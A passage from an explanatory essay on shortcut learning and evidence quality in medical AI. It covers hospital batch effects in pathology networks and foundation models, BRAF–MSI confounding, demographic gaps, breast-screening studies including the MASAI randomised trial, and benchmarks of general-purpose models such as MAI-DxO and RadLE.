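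The researchers then trained networks to predict all 58 features, first with the hospitals mixed and then with them kept apart. Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with the hospitals mixed, 51 had a lower AUC, and the networks could no longer predict 20. The table lists some of the features whose AUC fell significantly.

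| Cancer | Feature predicted | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Genetic ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung (squamous) | Genetic ancestry | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Bowel | Genetic ancestry | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Lung (squamous) | Three years without progression | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Head and neck | RHOA mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Bowel | RNF43 mutation | 0.688 | 0.494 |
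| Bowel | Mucinous type (the tumour produces a lot of mucus) | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Performance dropped much less for features that pathologists can see for themselves. The networks graded head and neck tumours equally well either way, and did only slightly worse at grading kidney tumours and telling the two main types of breast cancer apart. They could also still predict most of the mutations that the same group had predicted in earlier work, including TP53 in three kinds of cancer. This is mildly reassuring for cancer detection, which also depends on visible features, but Howard and colleagues didn't test detection.

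The ancestry results have the clearest explanation. The University of Chicago was the only institution whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry, so a network could learn to associate its staining with African ancestry. Such a network should mislabel Chicago's patients of European ancestry. The networks trained with mixed hospitals did wrongly label tissue from those patients as African significantly more often than the networks trained without Chicago's slides. This evidence is limited, because only 3 of the 20 patients in this check had European ancestry, but it is consistent with the fall from 0.798 to 0.507.

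A fall in this test doesn't prove that the slides contain no sign of the feature. For example, the AUC for RNF43 in bowel cancer dropped to chance when Howard and colleagues kept the hospitals apart. But in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025), Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues trained a model on 731 patients from outside TCGA, and it predicted RNF43 mutations in TCGA's bowel cancers with an AUC of 0.80. The earlier networks may have had too few mutated tumours to learn from, and the groups for bowel cancer were sometimes uneven. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that some mutations were rare enough for chance to affect the results, and that their method can wrongly cancel a real biological link that appears at only one hospital.

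They offer the method as an easy check to run before external validation, which they still regard as the gold standard. All the slides in one archive may share features that slides elsewhere lack, and separating the archive's slides by hospital can't reveal that.

### Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

Most developers of pathology software no longer train a network from scratch. They start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides to turn tiles into feature vectors, and train a much smaller program to make a diagnosis from those vectors. Since foundation models are trained on slides from many hospitals, one might hope that they learn to ignore the differences between them.

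In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024), Kömen, Dippel and colleagues tested nine of these models and found that batch effects remained. A batch effect is a technical difference between groups of samples, such as a difference in how hospitals stain their slides. The largest model had 1.1 billion adjustable values, and the one with the most training data had learned from 1.5 million slides. The researchers took lung cancer slides from five institutions and the CAMELYON16 slides from two Dutch hospitals, then trained simple classifiers to identify the source of each tile from its feature vector. For most models, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on the lung slides, where guessing would give about 20%, and almost perfect on CAMELYON16. After stain normalisation, accuracy for most models was still above 80% on the lung slides and 97% on CAMELYON16.

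The newer models, which generally do better on medical tasks, tended to reveal more clearly which hospital a slide came from. A model that captures more detail about the tissue probably also captures more about the staining.

Encoding the hospital is harmless if the final program doesn't use it, so Kömen and colleagues ran a second experiment, this time on detecting cancer. They built training sets of 30,000 CAMELYON16 tiles, half of them cancerous, and varied how many of the cancerous tiles came from each hospital. In the balanced set, half of each hospital's tiles showed cancer. In the most extreme set, all the cancerous tiles came from one hospital and all the normal tiles from the other. The test tiles reversed this extreme arrangement, so a program that relied only on the hospital would get every one of them wrong.

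Programs trained on the balanced set were more than 90% accurate, but with the extreme set, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. We should be cautious about the extreme result, because the cancer and the hospital each predicted the label perfectly in that training set. The set in which 83% of one hospital's tiles and 17% of the other's showed cancer is more informative, because judging by the hospital gave the wrong answer for one tile in six and the tissue was a much better guide. Accuracy still dropped significantly, so the programs were relying partly on the hospital. Some newer models, including Virchow and UNI, were somewhat more resistant to this than older ones, even though the hospital was easier to identify from their features.

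The experiment shows what can happen in badly collected data, but it doesn't undermine the CAMELYON16 contest. The contest's slides did carry a hospital signature, but the algorithms had almost nothing to gain from it because cancer was about equally common in the slides from both hospitals. By Kömen and colleagues' count, 95 of the 245 slides from one hospital (39%) and 65 of the 154 from the other (42%) contained cancer. A program that labeled only the slides from the second hospital as cancer would have an AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

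The hospital signature can cause errors even without a trained classifier. Some software searches a library for the most similar tiles and shows them to the pathologist. Kömen and colleagues measured the distances between feature vectors and found that cancerous tiles from the other hospital were about as far from a cancerous reference tile as normal tiles from the same hospital were. A search for tiles similar to a cancerous one could therefore return healthy tissue with matching staining.

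The following year, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen reached a similar conclusion in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). They measured whether biology or the medical centre had more influence on the features of ten models. Biology had more influence in only one, and only slightly. Pretraining seems to have made the programs built on these models better at their tasks without removing the hospital's influence, so developers still need to balance their data and test at hospitals the program hasn't seen.

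### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

Even if every laboratory used identical stains and scanners, a model could still learn to detect the wrong thing. The best-studied case involves two biomarkers in bowel cancer. A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment.

Cells normally repair small copying errors in their DNA. When a tumour's repair system is faulty, errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites, a condition known as microsatellite instability (MSI). *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* explains that demand for MSI tests rose sharply after 2017, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a type of immunotherapy for solid tumours with the condition. MSI changes how a tumour looks. Immune cells often invade it, it may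 produce a lot of mucus, and its cells tend to be poorly organised. Both neural networks and pathologists can learn to recognise these signs.

Mutations in the BRAF gene can drive a tumour's growth. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes how, in cancers that aren't inherited, the most common BRAF mutation often occurs with chemical tags that spread across the DNA and switch genes off. These tags can silence MLH1, a gene that the repair system needs. Tumours with a BRAF mutation are therefore much more likely than others to have MSI, and a network trained to predict BRAF mutations can do fairly well by detecting the visual features of MSI.

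In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 patients with bowel cancer have MSI, and 75 of those 150 also have a BRAF mutation. Another 50 BRAF mutations occur among the 850 patients without MSI. A program that detects MSI perfectly and reports it as a BRAF mutation would find 75 of the 125 mutations, a sensitivity of 60%. It would correctly report no mutation in 800 of the 875 patients without one, a specificity of 91%. Its AUC would be 0.76, although it has no information about BRAF beyond what MSI provides. Within each group, patients with MSI and patients without it, its AUC would be only 0.5.

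Real models come close to this. Gustav and colleagues trained a model to predict many mutations at once and tested it on 645 patients from two groups not used in training. Its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. It did best on the mutations that usually accompany MSI and worse on three that don't, for which the AUCs were 0.65 to 0.72. Among patients without MSI, its scores separated mutated from unmutated tumours only modestly, with AUCs of about 0.60 to 0.70, and only 39 of those patients had a BRAF mutation. The model seems to have detected only a little about BRAF apart from MSI.

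Leaving MSI out of the training labels made almost no difference. In one test group, the AUC for BRAF fell from 0.83 to 0.82. This is unsurprising, because the slides still showed signs of MSI, and those signs still helped the model predict the BRAF labels.

Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas at the University of Warwick led a much larger study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026. It covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The researchers examined which biomarkers tend to occur together, then tested models within groups of patients who matched on one of the related features. A model that detects the biomarker itself should be about as accurate within a group as across all the patients, but accuracy often fell substantially. Models for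 MSI in bowel cancer did worse once the researchers separated the patients by other molecular features, so those features can distort predictions of MSI, just as MSI can distort predictions of other biomarkers.

The related feature is sometimes one that pathologists already record. Nearly every cancer report includes something like a grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain biomarkers, AI systems scored just over 80% while predictions from grade alone scored around 75%. If guessing would score 50%, grade alone provides about five sixths of the AI's improvement over guessing. Readers couldn't tell this if a developer published only the 80%.

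Shahamatdar and colleagues found the same thing in lung cancer in *Deceptive Learning in Histopathology* (2024), using a different kind of test. They trained networks to tell tumours with a mutation in the EGFR gene from tumours with one in the KRAS gene. The networks did better than chance by recognising growth patterns that are more common with one mutation than the other. They failed on a harder set of samples, prepared by cutting out small areas of tissue with a laser. Networks trained to detect tumours, or to identify the organ in which a tumour had started, did learn strategies that the researchers judged robust, so the failure with mutations doesn't show that networks can't recognise cancer.

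### When a correlated feature is useful

Gustav and colleagues don't think reliance on MSI is a defect. They describe the appearance of these tumours as an "integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that MSI and the mutations that accompany it produce a single appearance, and a model that responds to it is responding to real biology. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, who co-wrote the Warwick study, instead compares relying on MSI to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas.

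Both descriptions are fair, just as umbrellas are good evidence of rain but don't explain the weather. Unlike the link between pen marks and cancer, the link between BRAF and MSI has a biological cause, which operates wherever the patient is treated. That is why the model of Gustav and colleagues kept most of its accuracy on outside patients. For the same reason, external validation won't reveal this kind of shortcut, just as it doesn't reveal reliance on chest drains, so researchers have to test within subgroups.

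Whether the correlation is good enough depends on how the hospital uses it. Suppose the hospital can afford to test the DNA of only 150 of the 1,000 patients in the example above. Testing patients chosen at random would find about 19 BRAF mutations on average, while testing those flagged by the program would find 75. Gustav and colleagues have this kind of pre-screening in mind, particularly for hospitals with little money, and the Warwick researchers also accept that such models could help with triage.

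But a hospital that already tests its bowel cancers for MSI would gain nothing from this program, since the MSI result would pick out the same 150 patients. The Warwick comparison with grade raises the same objection. It seems to me the most practical objection in this debate, because a hospital can settle it by checking what the software adds to the information it already has.

The program would be unsafe for choosing a treatment. Of the 150 patients it flags, 75 don't have the mutation, and it misses 50 patients who do, all of them without MSI. A doctor who trusted it would never find a BRAF mutation in a patient without MSI. The Warwick researchers conclude that current models can't replace molecular tests.

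The correlation may also be weaker in some clinics. The biological link with BRAF applies mainly to cancers that aren't inherited, so a clinic that sees many families with inherited bowel cancer would probably get more false alarms.

### Differences between groups of patients

A model that relies on a correlated feature will tend to do worse for patients in whom the correlation is weaker, and these may be patients of a particular race, sex or age. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a study of this problem, published in December 2025 by a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School. The team tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer and compared their accuracy by patients' self-reported race, gender and age.

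All four models were less accurate for some groups, and the researchers found disparities in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. Some of the tasks involved detecting cancer in the breast, kidney, thyroid or stomach, so this evidence bears more directly on diagnosis than the work on mutations does. However, the 29% figure measures only how common the gaps were, so it doesn't show how serious they were.

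Yu's team offers three explanations. The models had fewer training slides to learn from for some groups. Some cancers are also rarer in certain groups, which could explain why gaps remained even where the numbers of slides were similar. Finally, the models may have used the visible effects of certain mutations to identify the type of cancer, and so done worse in groups where those mutations are less common. Only the last explanation describes a shortcut in the sense used here. A model trained on too few slides from young women may rely on the right features and still detect them poorly.

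Yu says that the models infer demographic information from the slides, which pathologists are not thought to be able to do. The models may do this partly by detecting differences between hospitals. Howard and colleagues' networks also seemed able to detect ancestry in breast cancer slides, but the AUC fell to chance when the researchers trained and tested them on slides from different hospitals. A model that does badly for African American patients might be responding to the laboratories that prepared their slides, in which case a different mix of hospitals could change the gap without any change in the patients. For bowel cancer, the AUC for ancestry was still 0.795 with the hospitals separated, which suggests that staining is unlikely to be the only explanation.

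To reduce the gaps, the team developed a training method called FAIR-Path. It uses contrastive learning to make the model's feature vectors differ more between types of cancer and less between demographic groups. The Harvard article says that this reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one.

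Larger pretrained models may help too. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports a 2024 study in which standard pathology systems performed differently across demographic groups and foundation models partly reduced the differences. But models of this kind still reveal which hospital a slide came from, so a smaller gap doesn't show that a model has stopped using the hospital's signature. Yu's team is now working with institutions in other countries to measure the gaps where both patients and laboratories differ.

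## Breast screening: from retrospective superiority to a randomised trial

Researchers have tested AI more rigorously in breast screening than in any of the cases above. The claim that it outperforms doctors began, as usual, with a comparison on stored images. In January 2026, a Swedish team published the final results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women, which provides much stronger evidence for a narrower claim.

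In a screening programme, women without symptoms have breast X-rays (mammograms) every one to three years. A radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests, which may include a biopsy. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge every examination and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third. In the United States, one radiologist usually decides. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reports that screening finds cancer in 6 to 8 of every 1,000 women and misses between 15% and 35% of cancers. Some of the missed cancers, called interval cancers, cause symptoms before the next screening round.

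### Google's system and the original radiologists

The best-known claim of superiority comes from a team led by Google researchers. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues ran a neural network on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US, and compared its answers with radiologists' original decisions. The differences in the table are in percentage points.

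| Comparison | Fewer missed cancers | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| UK, against the first of two radiologists | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| US, against the single radiologist | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| US, network trained only on UK images | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The British gains are small, and they are only over the first radiologist. The researchers claimed only that the network was at most 5 points worse than either the second radiologist or the decision the two radiologists reached together.

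The last row shows an external validation, in which the network kept most of its lead on American images. It therefore probably didn't rely heavily on the look of images from particular British clinics. But more than 99% of the American images came from one manufacturer's machines, so the test provides little evidence about other equipment.

The American radiologists were also fairly easy to beat. They had found 48% of the cancers and cleared 81% of the women without cancer, compared with 56% and 84% for the British-trained network. Freeman and colleagues point out that these radiologists did worse than is usual in American or European practice, and that the reason could be the mix of cases or the radiologists' expertise. Part of the reason may also be that the researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within 27 months of the mammogram. Some of those tumours may have been invisible at the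 time, which would lower the sensitivity of both the radiologists and the network.

McKinney and colleagues also ran a reader study in which six radiologists judged 500 of the American cases. The network outperformed all six, and its AUC was 0.115 higher than their average. However, radiologists read differently in an experiment than in the clinic, where cancer is rare and a patient is waiting for the result. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies that found different results in the two settings. In reader studies, AI had an average AUC of 0.87 for ordinary mammograms, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. When researchers used the radiologists' original decisions on consecutive screening patients, AI and the radiologists performed about equally well.

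### The dispute over code and data

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that outsiders couldn't check Google's result. Google's researchers had not released their code, and their written description left out settings needed to rebuild the system. For one of the system's three component networks, the description gave neither the optimisation method nor the length of training. Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that the images might have to stay private. If so, they wanted Google to release the network's prediction and the true label for each case, and to let some independent investigators verify the analysis.

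McKinney and six colleagues at Google replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum and noted that any researcher could apply for access to the British image database. They said that most of the code built on software Google had already published, and that much of the rest would be of little use outside the company. They declined to release the trained network. They argued that regulators would probably class it as a medical device, so people might misuse it if it were freely available, and that releasing it might also expose information about the patients in its training data. They added that medical technology has to remain a sustainable business.

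The addendum largely deals with the complaint about settings, and the concern about patients' privacy is reasonable. But the reply doesn't help anyone look for shortcuts. A network rebuilt from the description might learn different cues than the original did. Outsiders would need to run the original, or at least see its score for each case, to find out what it relied on. With the scores and some basic facts about each examination, they could have run subgroup tests without seeing any mammograms. The reply doesn't directly address that proposal.

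### What stored mammograms leave out

The UK National Screening Committee commissioned Freeman and colleagues to find out whether the evidence justified using AI in screening. They found 12 relevant studies, none of which had measured AI's accuracy in live screening. Three compared AI with the original radiologists' decisions, for 79,910 women in total. Of the 36 AI systems in those three studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists.

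The figure of 34 is less damning than it sounds, because 31 of the systems were entries in one contest and another combined the best eight entries. Hospitals wouldn't have been considering most of these. But on mammograms from 68,008 consecutive Swedish women, even the winner could match the first radiologist's sensitivity only by raising 120 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, compared with the radiologist's 33. To match the sensitivity of the consensus, it needed 188, compared with 15.

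The two systems that beat a single radiologist were Google's and one of three commercial products in another Swedish study. At the first radiologist's specificity, that product had a sensitivity of 81.9%, compared with 77.4% for the radiologist. The other two products reached about 67%. The researchers didn't name the products, so a hospital couldn't use the result to choose between them.

Freeman and colleagues accepted only tests on women from centres that weren't in the training data, which is why they counted Google's American result and not its British one. But even external validation doesn't solve verification bias, which arises in stored data because doctors do biopsies mainly on women whom a radiologist has recalled. If AI flags a woman whom the original radiologists cleared, the records will show that it was right only if she was diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up period.

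Suppose that 100 women in an archive had cancer. The radiologists flagged 70 of them and the AI also flagged 70, but only 55 women were in both groups. Follow-up was short and revealed only a third of the cancers the radiologists missed.

| Who flagged the cancer | Actual cancers | Cancers on record |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 55 |
| Radiologists only | 15 | 15 |
| AI only | 15 | 5 |
| Neither | 15 | 5 |
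| Total | 100 | 80 |

According to the records, the radiologists found 70 of 80 cancers (88%) and AI found 60 of 80 (75%). In fact, both found 70% of all the cancers, so the records overstate both detection rates, but they overstate the radiologists' rate more. They also count 10 of the cancers that AI found as false alarms.

Studies that use stored data can also miss AI's mistakes. Some researchers tested whether AI could pick out mammograms so likely to be normal that no radiologist needs to see them. In one Swedish study, AI would have removed 53% of the examinations from the radiologists' workload, along with 10% of the cancers that radiologists had found. The researchers did not follow up the women whom the radiologists had cleared, so a cancer that both the radiologists and AI missed did not count against AI. Freeman and colleagues think stored data are more likely to overstate AI's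 sensitivity and understate its specificity, although the size and direction of the bias depend on how often AI and the radiologists agree.

### Longer follow-up and use in the clinic

Longer follow-up reduces verification bias because more of the missed cancers are diagnosed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports how a version of Google's system performed on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening round. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, or about 9 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers,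 and the researchers found no systematic differences between demographic groups.

This is much stronger evidence than the 2020 comparison. But when the researchers ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset its threshold. A hospital that relied on the archive result alone might have started with the wrong threshold, though the shift doesn't prove that the system had learned a shortcut.

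PRAIM, a German study published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, examined what happens when radiologists can see AI's advice, which none of the evidence above shows. It covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled some examinations as normal, and displayed a warning if a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3).

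PRAIM was observational, and the radiologists decided when to use the software. If they tended to turn it on for suspicious examinations, the AI group would have contained more cancers to begin with. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination and for the software's score, but they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for using the software. They also counted an examination as AI-supported even if only one of the two radiologists had used the software, which could have made its effect look smaller. They had no results yet for interval cancers, so they could not count the cancers that screening missed.

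### The MASAI trial

Randomisation solves the problem of radiologists choosing when to use AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They excluded 19 from the analysis.

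In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial tested whether radiologists with AI, usually working alone, could do as well as two radiologists without it. It did not test AI on its own, since at least one radiologist read every examination.

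The numbers of cancers in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, a good measure of what screening misses. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher (P = 0.41), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that it did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more. The result met that standard narrowly, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

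Some news coverage, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, went further and presented the 12% as an established reduction. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 vs 89), fewer classed as T2 or above, which generally means larger than 2 cm (38 vs 48), and fewer of the types that tend to be more aggressive (43 vs 59). But Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

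The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031). Most of it came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers had assigned the women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of tumours, yet the AI group had about 65 more diagnoses. Some of these were presumably early diagnoses of cancers that doctors would find in the other group only at the next screening round or later. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Both raise the measured sensitivity, but only early diagnosis can help the patient.

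*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some harmless cancers would also fit that description. A benefit is also more plausible because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and include some of those most likely to be overdiagnosed. The next screening round should provide a better test, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, doctors should then find fewer of them in the AI group.

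The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram. For women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This group had far fewer cancers than the whole trial, so its figures are less certain.

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). This implies about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2. The saving in time might be smaller, since radiologists may take longer over an examination if they know that no colleague will check it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists in the interim analysis found 6.1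 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052). In a later analysis, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0.

### Shortcuts in a randomised trial

Many of the shortcuts in earlier sections could not have produced the MASAI result. The software scored each mammogram before a radiologist had read it, so the image could not contain a clue left by the current diagnosis, such as a pen mark or a chest drain. The trial assigned women to groups at random, so the software could not gain an advantage by recognising a clinic or a machine where cancer was more common, as the chest X-ray networks did. When the software flagged a tumour, the radiologist could recall the woman for a biopsy, which avoids the main verification problem with archives.

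The software may still have used shortcuts. Suppose one clinic had an older machine and mostly screened older women, who are more likely to have breast cancer. The software might have learned to give higher scores to images from that machine, which would have sent more of them to a second radiologist. The extra readings might have found more cancers, which would correctly have counted as a benefit in the trial. But the benefit could disappear when the clinic bought a new machine. The radiologists may also have caught some of the software's mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software and radiologists together worked in this programme, but it can't show which image features the software used.

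It is also uncertain how well the combination would work elsewhere. The researchers tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. They did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether AI helped some ethnic groups more than others.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so under MASAI's rules it would have sent more of them to two radiologists. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 was almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). The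 newer version is probably at least as good, but the trial didn't test it.

MASAI did not measure whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths, which would take much longer. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute measure because they tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis, but the trial did not show that AI reduces them. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* that researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness. If those results are also favourable, she said, there could be a strong case for widespread use.

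### Other trials

When the final results of MASAI came out in January 2026, Allegretto described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). A larger one may follow in the UK, where the government announced in 2025 that a trial called EDITH would involve nearly 700,000 women. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another randomised Swedish trial, but that one tested using AI to choose which women should have an MRI scan after a clear mammogram.

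ScreenTrustCAD, a non-randomised Swedish study of 55,581 women, came closer to testing AI without radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that if the AI score was above a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore count how many cancers each combination of readers would have found: 250 for the two radiologists, 246 for AI as the only initial reader, and 269 for all three. But even when AI was the only initial reader, the women it flagged went to the consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whom to recall.

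## General-purpose AI models reading medical images

Most of the systems in the earlier sections did one task, such as detecting melanoma or scoring mammograms. The boldest claims of 2025 and 2026 are about general AI models, which also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers trained them on far more varied material than the X-rays of one or two hospitals, so they may be less likely to depend on a particular scanner or ruler. But these models receive a question along with the image, and the question can reveal the answer, as the handwritten labels on tissue slides did.

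### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). Using OpenAI's GPT-5, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of a set of difficult cases, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1% with reference materials and 22% without them. The "4 times" in the headline compares the system with physicians who had no reference materials, and it was 2.3 times as accurate as those who had them.

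The 304 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes puzzling cases for doctors to work through. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the test was not part of the real doctors' investigation. A third model grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

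The orchestrator makes one model play five doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for errors. Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short, simple prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, so the orchestrator added only about four points. It also cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. It helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia.

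The physicians were general practitioners and internists working alone. Hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, but Microsoft included neither in the comparison, and the generalists had to name rare diseases in patients they would normally refer. Kantrowitz (2025) points out in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* that the physicians in the 2025 round also could not search the web or talk to colleagues.

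The *Science* study added 325 cases from the records of emergency patients admitted to hospital. The system diagnosed 80.3% of them and the physicians 46.8%. These cases are closer to ordinary medicine, but the reference standard is less reliable. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. If the unreviewed records have errors at a similar rate, even a doctor who was always right would score well below 100%.

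This exercise doesn't show whether a model can read a scan, because it is mostly in writing. A participant who orders a CT scan gets a description of the findings. One sample case begins by stating that imaging showed cloudy patches in the lungs, which a chest X-ray network would have to detect for itself. Another claim that AI outperforms doctors, from April 2026, has the same limit. *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) notes that the model processed only text.

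### Radiology's Last Exam

RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam") tests how well AI models read medical images. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released it in July 2026, with results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

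The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose two models both get 120 cases right with full confidence. The first guesses at the other 80 with full confidence and gets them all wrong, which costs it 800 of its 1,200 points and leaves it with 400. The second answers "I don't know" to those 80 and keeps its 1,200. Their raw accuracy is the same, but a hospital would much rather have the second.

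The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and came close to the radiologists, so much of the radiologists' lead seems to come from judging better when they might be wrong. The radiologists were ahead on both measures, so these results don't support a claim that AI outperforms them.

The models had improved quickly, though. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the team's paper on the first version of the test, compared models with four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. The radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken the trainees. The July 2026 ranking may not last long either, and the team plans to keep adding new models.

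*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialised radiology model and compares it with general-purpose models on mock papers for a British radiology exam. None of the general-purpose models passed any of the papers. The developers have an obvious interest in that result, and they acknowledge that their estimated pass marks were stricter than those their own experts arrived at.

### How to answer without the image

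A good score on questions about images doesn't show that the model used the images. The question "Where is the fracture?" implies that there is one. In multiple-choice questions, the right answer may be longer or more specific than the others. A patient history can also greatly narrow the possible diagnoses. A doctor should use the history too, but a model that gets the answer from the history alone hasn't shown that it can read the scan.

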